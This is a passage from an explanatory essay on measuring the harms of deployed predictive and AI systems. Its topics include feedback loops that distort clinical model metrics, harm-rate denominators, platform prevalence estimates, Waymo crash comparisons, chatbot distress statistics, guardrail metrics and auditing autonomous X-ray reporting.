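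*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it doesn't use ECMO on them. Retraining the model on these deaths would lower its survival predictions even further.

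A prediction can prevent people from learning whether it was right, even when it doesn't change the patient's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a prediction leads doctors to withdraw treatment from someone who would have died anyway, it hasn't changed the outcome, but the death is no evidence that the prediction was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a partial remedy: give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Those patients are useful for comparison, but doctors may have treated them because they seemed stronger than the forecast suggested.

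### What a rise or fall in AUC means

AUC can rise when patients benefit as well as when they are harmed. Under the assumptions above, only one group's treatment changes, so AUC rises when the difference in outcomes between the groups widens. This can happen because the group with the worse outlook does even worse, as in the radiotherapy example, or because the group with the better outlook does even better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination.

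| What the model predicts | Earlier policy | If AUC rises, deployment was | If AUC falls, deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, such as survival; likely survivors get treatment | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome, such as survival; likely survivors get treatment | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; high-risk people get treatment | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
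| A bad outcome, such as a heart attack; high-risk people get treatment | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the top row. The rise in its AUC alone does not show whether patients gained or lost, because a rise means harm in two rows and benefit in the other two. If the assumptions hold, knowing the earlier policy and what the model predicts is enough to tell which occurred.

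The theorem's conditions will often fail, since it doesn't cover hospitals that already treat some patients and not others, as most do, or models that use many features, some of them continuous, as most do. Drift can also move the AUC for reasons unrelated to the new policy, and the table would then give the wrong answer. A policy may also hurt a group that the model's inputs do not identify. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for looking back at a model deployed without proper evaluation.

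These limits weaken the table much more than the warning. One realistic case in which AUC rises while survival falls is enough to show that a rising AUC doesn't guarantee safety.

### Warnings that look wrong because they worked

The bottom row of the table describes most early-warning systems. Nobody received the extra treatment before deployment, the model identifies people at high risk, and successful treatment lowers the AUC.

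Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never drops. When the hospital later compares predictions with outcomes, the warning looks like a false alarm, and the model seems to overestimate the risk.

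Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model marks 100 of 1,000 patients as high-risk. Without warnings, 50 of those 100 would have the drop in blood pressure, as would 45 of the other 900. Acting on the warnings prevents 30 of the 50 cases.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among the 100 high-risk patients | 50 | 20 |
| Cases among the other 900 | 45 | 45 |
| All cases | 95 | 65 |
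| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |
| Share of cases the model missed | 45 / 95 = 47% | 45 / 65 = 69% |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Every performance metric here gets worse even though 30 patients avoided a dangerous complication. If staff had prevented all 50 cases, the AUC would have been 0.45, which is worse than chance. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* makes the general point that the more a model improves outcomes, the more its measured performance understates its real performance. If a hospital switched off the model because its AUC had fallen, staff would no longer prevent those 30 cases.

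This makes some well-known bad results harder to interpret. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had deployed. At one large academic centre, the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and produced alerts in 18% of hospitalizations. van Amsterdam and colleagues note that AUC may be low after deployment because a model works poorly in a new hospital or because its use has improved care. Poor prediction seems the more likely explanation here, because the alerts would have had to prevent a great deal of sepsis to produce figures this bad. In the invented ward, preventing 60% of the cases among high-risk patients raised the share of missed cases only from about half to about two-thirds. But the figures alone can't rule out some contribution from successful treatment.

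### Why perfect calibration can be a bad sign

A calibration check would have flagged both invented examples. The cancer model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did after deployment. The blood pressure model predicted a 50% risk for a group of patients, but only 20% of them developed the problem. The first mismatch occurred because patients were harmed and the second because they benefited, and a monitoring team that treated both as ordinary drift would miss this difference.

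van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about models that stay calibrated. Under the same assumptions, suppose that a model is well calibrated on historical data and is still well calibrated once doctors use it to decide on treatment. Then for each group, either the treatment policy did not change, or it changed where the treatment has no effect on the outcome. The reasoning is short. The old prediction records how often the outcome happened under the old policy. If it happens just as often under the new policy, the change of policy has made no difference to it.

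The paper concludes that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. This is a little too strong, because the proof concerns only the outcome that the model predicts. If the cancer centre had instead stopped radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. Those patients would also have avoided the side effects, which was the reason for using a model. The result concerns group averages, so a treatment that saves ten people in a group and kills ten others would also leave calibration unchanged.

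Stable calibration is reassuring when a system isn't meant to change outcomes, such as one that only helps a hospital plan how many beds it needs. If a system is meant to prevent deaths, stable calibration suggests that it isn't preventing any, unless drift has hidden the effect.

### What to monitor instead

Accuracy still matters. The warnings in the invented ward could prevent 30 cases only because the model had correctly identified patients at high risk. If the warnings had been random, staff would have gone to the wrong beds. A sudden fall in AUC is also a good reason to check for broken data feeds or a change in the mix of patients, but it doesn't show whether people are better or worse off.

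To tell whether a system is harming people, the operator has to look at outcomes and at how treatment changed. In the radiotherapy example, recording how many patients in each group got treatment and how many survived would have revealed the problem. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. A fall in the model's accuracy may be a sign of success if clinicians usually follow its recommendations, but that is much less plausible if they ignore them.

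Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead because other things change at the same time. For example, a hospital might introduce a sepsis model in the same month as new antibiotic guidelines. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test a cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers get access to the model, then compare outcomes for patients of caregivers with and without it. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* counts only a handful of rigorous trials. It also cites reviews in which many AI early-warning systems had no effect on mortality and some may have lengthened stays in intensive care. This is some evidence that the gap between prediction and benefit exists in practice.

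A randomized comparison can also separate how well the model predicts from whether its warnings work, which ordinary monitoring mixes up. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that the patients in a trial who do not get the intervention give an unbiased estimate of how well the model predicts. In the invented ward, 50 out of 100 high-risk patients without warnings would still have the drop in blood pressure, so the hospital could see that the model's predictions had not gotten worse. Comparing 95 cases per 1,000 patients without warnings to 65 with them would show that the warnings worked. A hospital could continue this comparison by withholding the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients. This is harder to justify the better the model is, because the patients without warnings might come to harm.

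Official guidance has been slow to reflect this. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that 2021 to 2023 documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (a set of principles) and the European Medicines Agency (a paper) focused on monitoring predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect performance.

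### Predicting what treatment would do

Some of these problems could be avoided earlier by building models that estimate who would benefit from an intervention. The cancer centre wanted to know whom radiotherapy would help, but it predicted who would live longest. The care management programme made a similar substitution. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the people who would benefit most is a causal question, which health systems simplify by assuming that the neediest will benefit most.

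A prediction-under-intervention model estimates a patient's outcome under each available treatment. For the invented cancer patients, it would estimate a 60% chance of survival with or without radiotherapy for those with slow-growing tumours, and 40% with it and 20% without for those with fast-growing tumours. The right policy would then be to give radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours. Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend this approach where the data allow it. It needs either large randomized trials or observational data that include every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and it is hard to verify that no such factor is missing.

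Such models are also difficult to test, because predictions for treatments that a patient did not get cannot be checked directly. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) states that its main checks of predictive performance assumed that its estimates of the treatment effects were correct. An alternative method would have avoided this circularity, but it relied on other assumptions that the data did not support.

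Hospitals can rarely run a new trial every time they update a model. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use the trial of an earlier version instead. The researchers check what the updated model would have predicted for each patient in that trial, then calculate upper and lower limits on how those patients would have fared with it. They assume, among other things, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. If that is right, better accuracy does provide some evidence about outcomes.

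The assumption can be partly tested. If it holds, then where two models from the trial disagreed, patients whose doctors saw the correct prediction should not have done worse on average than those whose doctors saw the incorrect one. Passing this test does not prove the assumption. The evidence for the method so far comes from a simulation. The method also requires that predictions do not affect the true answer. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since telling a radiologist that an X-ray shows pneumonia does not change whether the patient has it. The requirement fails for the cancer centre, where a forecast of early death was correct for 60 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours under the old policy, and for 80 after the centre acted on it.

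## Harm measures that can be reported beside accuracy

Building a harm measure requires choosing what to count, what to divide the count by, the time period, the baseline for comparison, and the subgroups to measure. For the benefits tool, the measure could be the share of honest disabled claimants whose payments it wrongly stops in a week, compared with the share before the update.

### What to count and what to divide it by

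Tow counts can overstate the severity of crashes involving automated cars, although a tow is a fair sign of a serious crash in ordinary traffic. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the crash reports that companies running automated cars must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Jang attributes this to fleet operators towing any car that can't resume driving itself, even after a light knock.

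The choice of denominator, the number that a count of harms is divided by, can change whether an update appears to increase or reduce harm. Suppose a company updates its chatbot and people like the new version so much that they talk to it twice as often. Harmful incidents could then fall per conversation but rise per user.

| In one month | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
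| Conversations | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Users hurt by following bad medical advice | 500 | 800 |
| Harm rate per 100,000 users | 50 | 80 |
| Harm rate per 100,000 conversations | 5 | 4 |

After the update, the chatbot's rate of harm fell 20% per conversation but rose 60% per person, because the update doubled the average number of conversations per person. Both rates are correct, and the one per conversation is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the answers improved. The rate per person is better for deciding whether to keep the update, because dividing by conversations gives the company credit for making people use its product more.

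### Prevalence on social platforms

Social media companies often report prevalence, the estimated share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content. Each rule-breaking post therefore counts in proportion to how often it is viewed. Meta's *Sharing results* lists prevalence among five figures that the company publishes for Facebook and Instagram. The others are the number of posts it acted on, the share of those it found before users reported them, the number of appeals, and the number of posts it restored.

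Nobody can check every view, so Meta estimates prevalence from a sample. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting*, which covers the last quarter of 2021, describes the method:

1. Meta draws a sample of views, either at random or by strata. Stratified sampling divides the views into groups and samples each group separately.
2. At least two people compare the content of each sampled view with the rules. If they disagree, a third person decides.
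3. Meta divides the estimated number of rule-breaking views by the estimated number of all views.

Hate speech accounted for 0.02% to 0.03% of views on Facebook that quarter, or two to three views in every 10,000. Bullying and harassment accounted for 0.11% to 0.12%.

Such estimates are less reliable when the content is rare. If a random sample of 100,000 views contains 30 violations, the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.04%. If a sample of 10,000 contains none, the true share could still be 0.03%. For terrorist propaganda and drug sales, Meta published only an upper limit ("at most 0.05%" on Facebook). Labelling mistakes also matter more. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless view in 10,000 as a violation, they would add 0.01 percentage points to the estimate, a third to a half of the hate speech figure. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Meta's controls and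 calculations for that quarter, but gave no opinion on whether the company had labelled content correctly.

Prevalence also doesn't show how harm is spread among people. Suppose a million people each see 1,000 posts a week, and 0.03% of those views, or 300,000, are of posts that encourage self-harm. Those views could come from 300,000 people who saw one such post each, or from 1,000 people who saw 300 each, nearly a third of everything in their feeds. Prevalence is the same in both cases, though the second seems far more dangerous. A platform could tell them apart by also reporting how many users saw more than, say, ten such posts in a week. Bullying posts raise a related problem, because each one mainly hurts its target, who accounts for at most a few of its views.

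Prevalence measures rule-breaking rather than harm, so it can fall when a platform relaxes its rules. This makes it hard to compare Meta's figures from before and after its 2025 policy changes. Prevalence can also fall because a platform removes more borderline posts, including many that broke no rule. In that quarter of 2021, Facebook restored 54.1 million pieces of content it had treated as spam, while users appealed only 21,600 such decisions. Wrongful removals hurt the people who posted, so an operator should report them beside prevalence.

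### Crashes per million miles

Road safety researchers have long measured crashes per mile, a rate that can also serve as a harm measure for driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
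|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo column comes from the company's mandatory reports to NHTSA and includes crashes that were someone else's fault. The human column comes from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and does not adjust for time of day. It gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely by place. For example, the benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

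NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The other rows have no such adjustment, so they probably understate Waymo's reduction slightly.

A correct comparison of crash rates between robotaxis and human drivers counts crashed vehicles on both sides, rather than crashes. Waymo gives the example of two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, though each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has the same record as each of those drivers, but its rate of 1 crash per 100 miles makes it look twice as dangerous. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported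 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independently supports the direction of the result. Teoh and colleagues read the written accounts of 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

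That 81% is close to Waymo's 82%, but the agreement is partly luck. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since the IIHS team used the whole urban area and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. The team's rate for Waymo's cars is also lower, because they dropped minor crashes, and they calculate a reduction of 76% instead of Waymo's 90%. Weighting by location seems fairer to a service that works mainly in dense districts. But a cruder method that doesn't depend on the company's model also shows a large reduction, which is reassuring.

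Critics have raised several objections to the comparison.

A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang, who included other driverless operators, found that 28% of the driverless crashes in the comparison caused an injury, against 66% of the human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell as much as injuries did. This is a good argument that empty seats don't explain the whole result. Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question, because an injury avoided when nobody was in the car reduces harm but isn't evidence of better driving.

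Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo points to a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. That largely answers the objection about old cars. The study doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers, and nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

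**Professional drivers.** A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans used New York's for-hire drivers as the baseline and got the opposite result. It put Waymo's rate of crashes with death or serious injury at 1.5 times theirs, according to *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). The researchers later retracted this safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. The analysis was also weak because it rested on three Waymo crashes, and a count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in one of the three, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers is still reasonable.

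**Deaths.** In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of self-driving cars, says Waymo needs a billion miles before anyone knows how its fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. In the IIHS figures, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, an average driver would be in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles studied for Waymo. Waymo's cars were in none, which is very little evidence of a difference. The last row of Waymo's own figures combines deaths with serious injuries, and it contains only about three crashes, compared with about 58 implied by the benchmark.

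**Extra driving.** A rate per mile doesn't account for how many miles people travel. At Waymo's published injury rates, its cars could drive up to 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a train journey replaces no driving, so every mile of it adds some risk. Waymo uses the wrong calculation when it says that it would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes.

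None of this can be repeated for Waymo's competitors. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For the others, researchers can only study the mix of crashes. Jang found that in fairly serious crashes, driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. This ratio is encouraging if robotaxis don't provoke rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, but it doesn't measure how often any company's cars crash.

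The combined evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers in the same cities. The size of the reduction depends on the benchmark, and the result doesn't carry over to other companies. A crash rate also leaves out some of the ways the cars annoy or endanger residents. According to Infobae, Koopman warns that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and understate traffic jams and unusual failures.

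### Signs of distress among chatbot users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in their messages, since chatbots have no equivalent of a police report.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
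| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two rows to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. Adding the rows would count some people twice, because one person can show several kinds of signs. The two columns in the second row measure slightly different things, since the user figure counts only explicit signs and the message figure also includes implicit ones.

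To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched for conversations that matched. It warns that small differences in measurement can change the results a great deal. Suppose that 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users will flag 560 people correctly and 999 incorrectly. The estimate would then be 0.16%, more than double the true 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but its post does not include the detector's error rates. OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis that may change materially, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

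A harm rate also depends on the period it covers. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year is between 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, and nearly 8%, if they are different people every week. These two extremes would call for very different responses.

These figures count people in distress, so they are not harm rates. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. Estimating harm would require a baseline, such as how similar people fare without a chatbot or with an earlier version. The figures show how many people a bad answer from ChatGPT could hurt, which is a good reason to measure the quality of its answers.

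OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the share of responses falling short of its own guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In a test built from difficult conversations, the new version met the guidelines 91% of the time and the previous one 77%. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so it would be wrong to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people. The guidelines are also open to dispute, since clinicians judging whether responses were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. These results are evidence that the model behaves better, which makes harm less likely, but nobody followed the users to find out whether they came to less harm.

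### Three ways to combine harm and performance

An operator that has a harm rate can publish it separately, combine it with performance into one score, or set a limit on it. Suppose the benefits office is also considering a more aggressive version of its tool, which catches more fraud but wrongly suspends more people's benefits. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Per week | Original | Updated | Aggressive |
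|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 240 | 210 | 290 |
| Honest claimants wrongly suspended | 200 | 150 | 280 |
| Wrongful suspension rate, disabled claimants | 2.0% | 9.0% | 2.9% |
| Score if a wrongful suspension costs half a fraud | 140 | 135 | **150** |
| Score if a wrongful suspension costs one fraud | 40 | **60** | 10 |
| At most 200 wrongful suspensions, and no subgroup above 3% | **Allowed** | Not allowed | Not allowed |

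The first three rows are separate figures. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement similarly advises hospitals to track a model's statistical performance, what happens to patients, and whether clinicians use the tool. Reporting figures separately hides the least information, but it does not determine which version to use, and a manager who wants the aggressive version can point to the row that favours it.

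A weighted score does settle it. The office subtracts harm from performance after multiplying it by a weight:

score = frauds caught − w × honest claimants wrongly suspended

With w = 0.5 the aggressive version scores best, and with w = 1 the updated version does. The office could defend either weight, so the real decision is the choice of w. The score also doesn't reflect anything left out of its formula, including the updated tool's treatment of disabled people. With any finite weight, enough extra performance can offset any amount of harm.

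A limit prevents that. The office picks the version with the best performance among those that satisfy

harm ≤ L

where L is the highest level of harm it will accept. Here only the original tool qualifies, and it would still be the only one if the aggressive version caught every fraud in the country. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a critic whose argument favours limits. A drug company cannot escape the rules on trials by saying that patients would have died of cancer anyway, and the critic sees no reason to let makers of self-driving cars excuse deaths that way. The analogy is strong as an argument for oversight during testing. It is weaker as an argument against weighing harms and benefits at all, because regulators do approve cancer drugs that kill some patients and save more.

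Limits have two weaknesses of their own. A limit gives no reason to reduce harm once the system is below it. If one version wrongly suspended 199 people and another 20, the rule would choose the first if it caught just one more fraud. A limit also implies a trade-off between catching fraud and avoiding harm, even if nobody states it. By choosing the original over the aggressive version, the office gives up catching 50 frauds to protect 80 people. A sensible arrangement is to set limits on the gravest harms and on subgroups, use a weighted score to choose among the versions that pass, and publish the separate figures so that others can disagree. Choosing L and training a model to stay within it are further problems.

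### Guardrail metrics

In a randomized test of a product change, also called an A/B test, a technology company shows the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. The company picks a success metric it hopes to improve, such as user approval, and often also picks guardrail metrics that must not get worse by more than a set margin. If a guardrail metric worsens by more than its margin, the company doesn't release the change, however much the success metric improved.

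The margin and the test have to be chosen together. Suppose the old and new versions each have 100,000 users, approval rises from 60% to 62%, and the number of users who report losing money rises from 100 to 120. The increase in harm is 0.02 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to +0.05. Since the interval includes zero, a company that blocks only statistically significant increases would release the new version, even though the data are also compatible with a 50% rise in harm.

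A stricter rule requires the top of the interval to be below the margin. With a margin of 0.02 points, the new version fails. But a safe version can also fail if the test is small. A new version exactly as safe as the old one would need about 190,000 users in each group to have an even chance of passing. For rare and serious harms, the test would need an impractical number of users, so the company will need other evidence.

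Guardrails also miss harms that take longer than the test to appear, such as slowly growing emotional dependence, and harms that fall equally on both test groups. If a new recommendation system encourages some users to harass others, the victims may be in either group, so comparing the groups will understate the damage.

### One death and many small losses

A total that combines different kinds of harm needs a rule for weighing them against each other, such as a death against a lost pound. Suppose a pharmacy chain is choosing between two versions of its software. One overcharges three million customers a year by £1 each. The other charges correctly but misses a dangerous combination of drugs, which kills one customer a year. A count of people harmed would absurdly rate the first version as three million times worse.

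The obvious fix is to weight each harm by its severity. If the chain treats a death as equivalent to a loss of £2 million, the £3 million of overcharging still counts as worse, but if it uses £10 million, the death does. Defenders of weights can say that a plain count also uses weights, since it treats every harm as equal, and that it is better to state the weights openly so people can criticize them. They can also point out that we all accept tiny risks of death for small gains, such as when we drive across town to save a pound. If three million people each accepted a one-in-three-million risk of death to save £1, one of them would die on average, but it is hard to say that any of them acted unreasonably.

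But that argument is about risks people choose for themselves, and the pharmacy's customers did not choose theirs. Many people would also say that no number of £1 losses adds up to a death, because nobody who loses £1 has a complaint comparable to that of the person who dies. A weighted total fits this view only if the weight on death is infinite. The chain would then have to spend any sum to remove even the smallest risk of a death, so it could never afford to dispense medicine.

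There are also practical objections. The operator picks the weights, and in this example raising a weight from £2 million to £10 million reverses the result. Deaths are usually rare, so giving them a high weight makes the total jump from year to year largely by chance, and may hide a steady rise in smaller harms.

Weights seem most defensible between harms of a similar kind, such as a £10 overcharge and a £100 one. Deaths are better counted separately, with their own limit. An operator can also avoid much of the problem of choosing weights by reporting harm at several levels of severity, each including everything worse, as Waymo does with "serious injury or worse". Waymo includes deaths because a count of serious injuries alone would make a technology look safe if it caused many deaths but few serious injuries.

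## Where harm data come from and what they miss

Before anyone can calculate a harm rate, somebody has to notice each harm, connect it to the system and record it. A pharmacy chain can set a strict limit on deaths and still miss one, because the customer's family may blame the illness and the doctor who certifies the death may not know which drugs the pharmacy dispensed together. Operators have six main ways of learning about harm. The speeds in the table are rough because they vary widely between systems.

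| Source | Speed | Whom it leaves out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed outcomes, such as a later diagnosis or a court ruling | Weeks to years | People nobody follows up | Hospitals, courts, public agencies |
| Human audit of a random sample | Days to weeks | Nobody by design, but a small sample rarely contains rare harms | The operator, or an auditor it lets in |
| Complaints and appeals | Hours to weeks | People who don't know that a system hurt them, or can't face complaining | The operator or a regulator |
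| Incident reports from staff, manufacturers or the press | Days to months | People with ordinary or slow-building harms | Regulators, manufacturers, independent databases |
| Surveys of affected people | Weeks to months | People who don't answer, sometimes because of the harm | Whoever pays for the survey |
| AI classifiers that read the system's own traffic | Minutes to days | Non-users, and users whose harm never shows in the text | The operator |

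The best evidence of harm usually takes the longest to arrive. A cancer diagnosis can show that software misread a scan, but may come a year later. A classifier can assess a conversation within minutes, but it has no information about what the user did afterwards.

Complaints can miss nearly all harm. Facebook, for example, reversed far more spam removals than users appealed. Surveys reach people who would never complain, but they have their own bias. If 2% of customers were harmed and they are twice as likely as others to answer, the survey estimate will be almost 4%. If the worst affected are too ill to answer, the estimate will be too low.

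Outsiders rarely have access to the fast sources of harm data. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined conversations in which a chatbot feeds a user's delusions. Chatbot companies hold millions of conversations, but the researchers had to advertise for volunteers and work with a support group, and obtained usable logs from 19 people. They ask companies to share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

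### What a doubling of reports can mean

Suppose a system harms 1,000 people a month and one in twenty reports it, so the operator receives 50 reports. The next month, the operator receives 100. Each row below gives a possible explanation for the increase.

| What changed | People harmed | Share who report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm doubled | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Reporting doubled | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
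| Harm fell, and reporting rose even more | 800 | 12.5% | 100 |

A newspaper story about the system, or a more visible "report a problem" button, could easily double the share of people who report. A drop in reporting is more dangerous because it can hide an increase in harm. If harm doubles in the same month that the operator moves the complaint form to a page few people find, the number of reports could stay at 50.

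The operator can't distinguish these cases by analyzing the total alone. They need a second source that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report, and the obvious one is a random sample of users. If the system has 100,000 users, staff could pick 2,000 at random each month and find out what happened to them. They would expect to find about 20 harmed people if the true number is 1,000 and about 40 if it is 2,000, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. If a harm affects only ten of the 100,000 users, the sample would usually include none of them, and the operator would again have to rely on reports.

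### Auditing X-rays that no radiologist reads

An audit also needs someone who can judge whether the output was right, and automation can remove that person. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider a workflow in which an AI tool would sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal and report the normal ones by itself, so radiologists would read only the rest. This is attractive in the UK, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. UK rules currently forbid it because a human must sign off each report, but a tool from the company Oxipit already has European approval for this use.

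Hospitals traditionally check quality with discrepancy audits, which look for cases where readings of the same image disagree. If no radiologist reads the X-rays that the tool clears, there is no second reading to compare. The errors that remain visible are also the less dangerous ones. A radiologist can correct the mistake when the tool marks a healthy chest as abnormal, but nobody reads the X-ray when the tool clears a chest with a tumour.

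Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays. They doubt that hospitals could rely on adverse event reports instead, because people report few of the problems that medical devices cause.

Having radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays a tool has cleared is the right remedy, but it takes more work than it might seem. Studies have found that tools could detect over 99% of abnormal X-rays while clearing only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Suppose a group of hospitals takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 2,000 are abnormal. A tool that catches 99.5% of the abnormal X-rays and clears half of the normal ones will clear 4,010, 10 of them wrongly. If radiologists re-read a random 5% of the cleared X-rays, about 200, there is a 60% chance that they find no errors. If the tool deteriorates and misses 20 abnormal X-rays a month, there is still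 a 36% chance that they find none. One month without a detected error is therefore weak evidence that the tool is working well, and the hospitals would have to combine many months of results or re-read far more X-rays. They could also re-read more of the X-rays whose scores were only just low enough to clear, as long as they correct for this when they estimate the overall error rate.

Radiologists who re-read images to check an AI tool should not know what the tool concluded. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), four readers at each of two NHS trusts were asked to accept or reject an AI tool's findings on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The tools had probably not become more accurate, because the manufacturers had not updated them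 and the researchers had picked the X-rays at random. The researchers suggest that the readers may have started to trust the tools too readily, but the readers may simply have become less strict about what they accepted. In either case, the rise in agreement would not show that the tool was safe.

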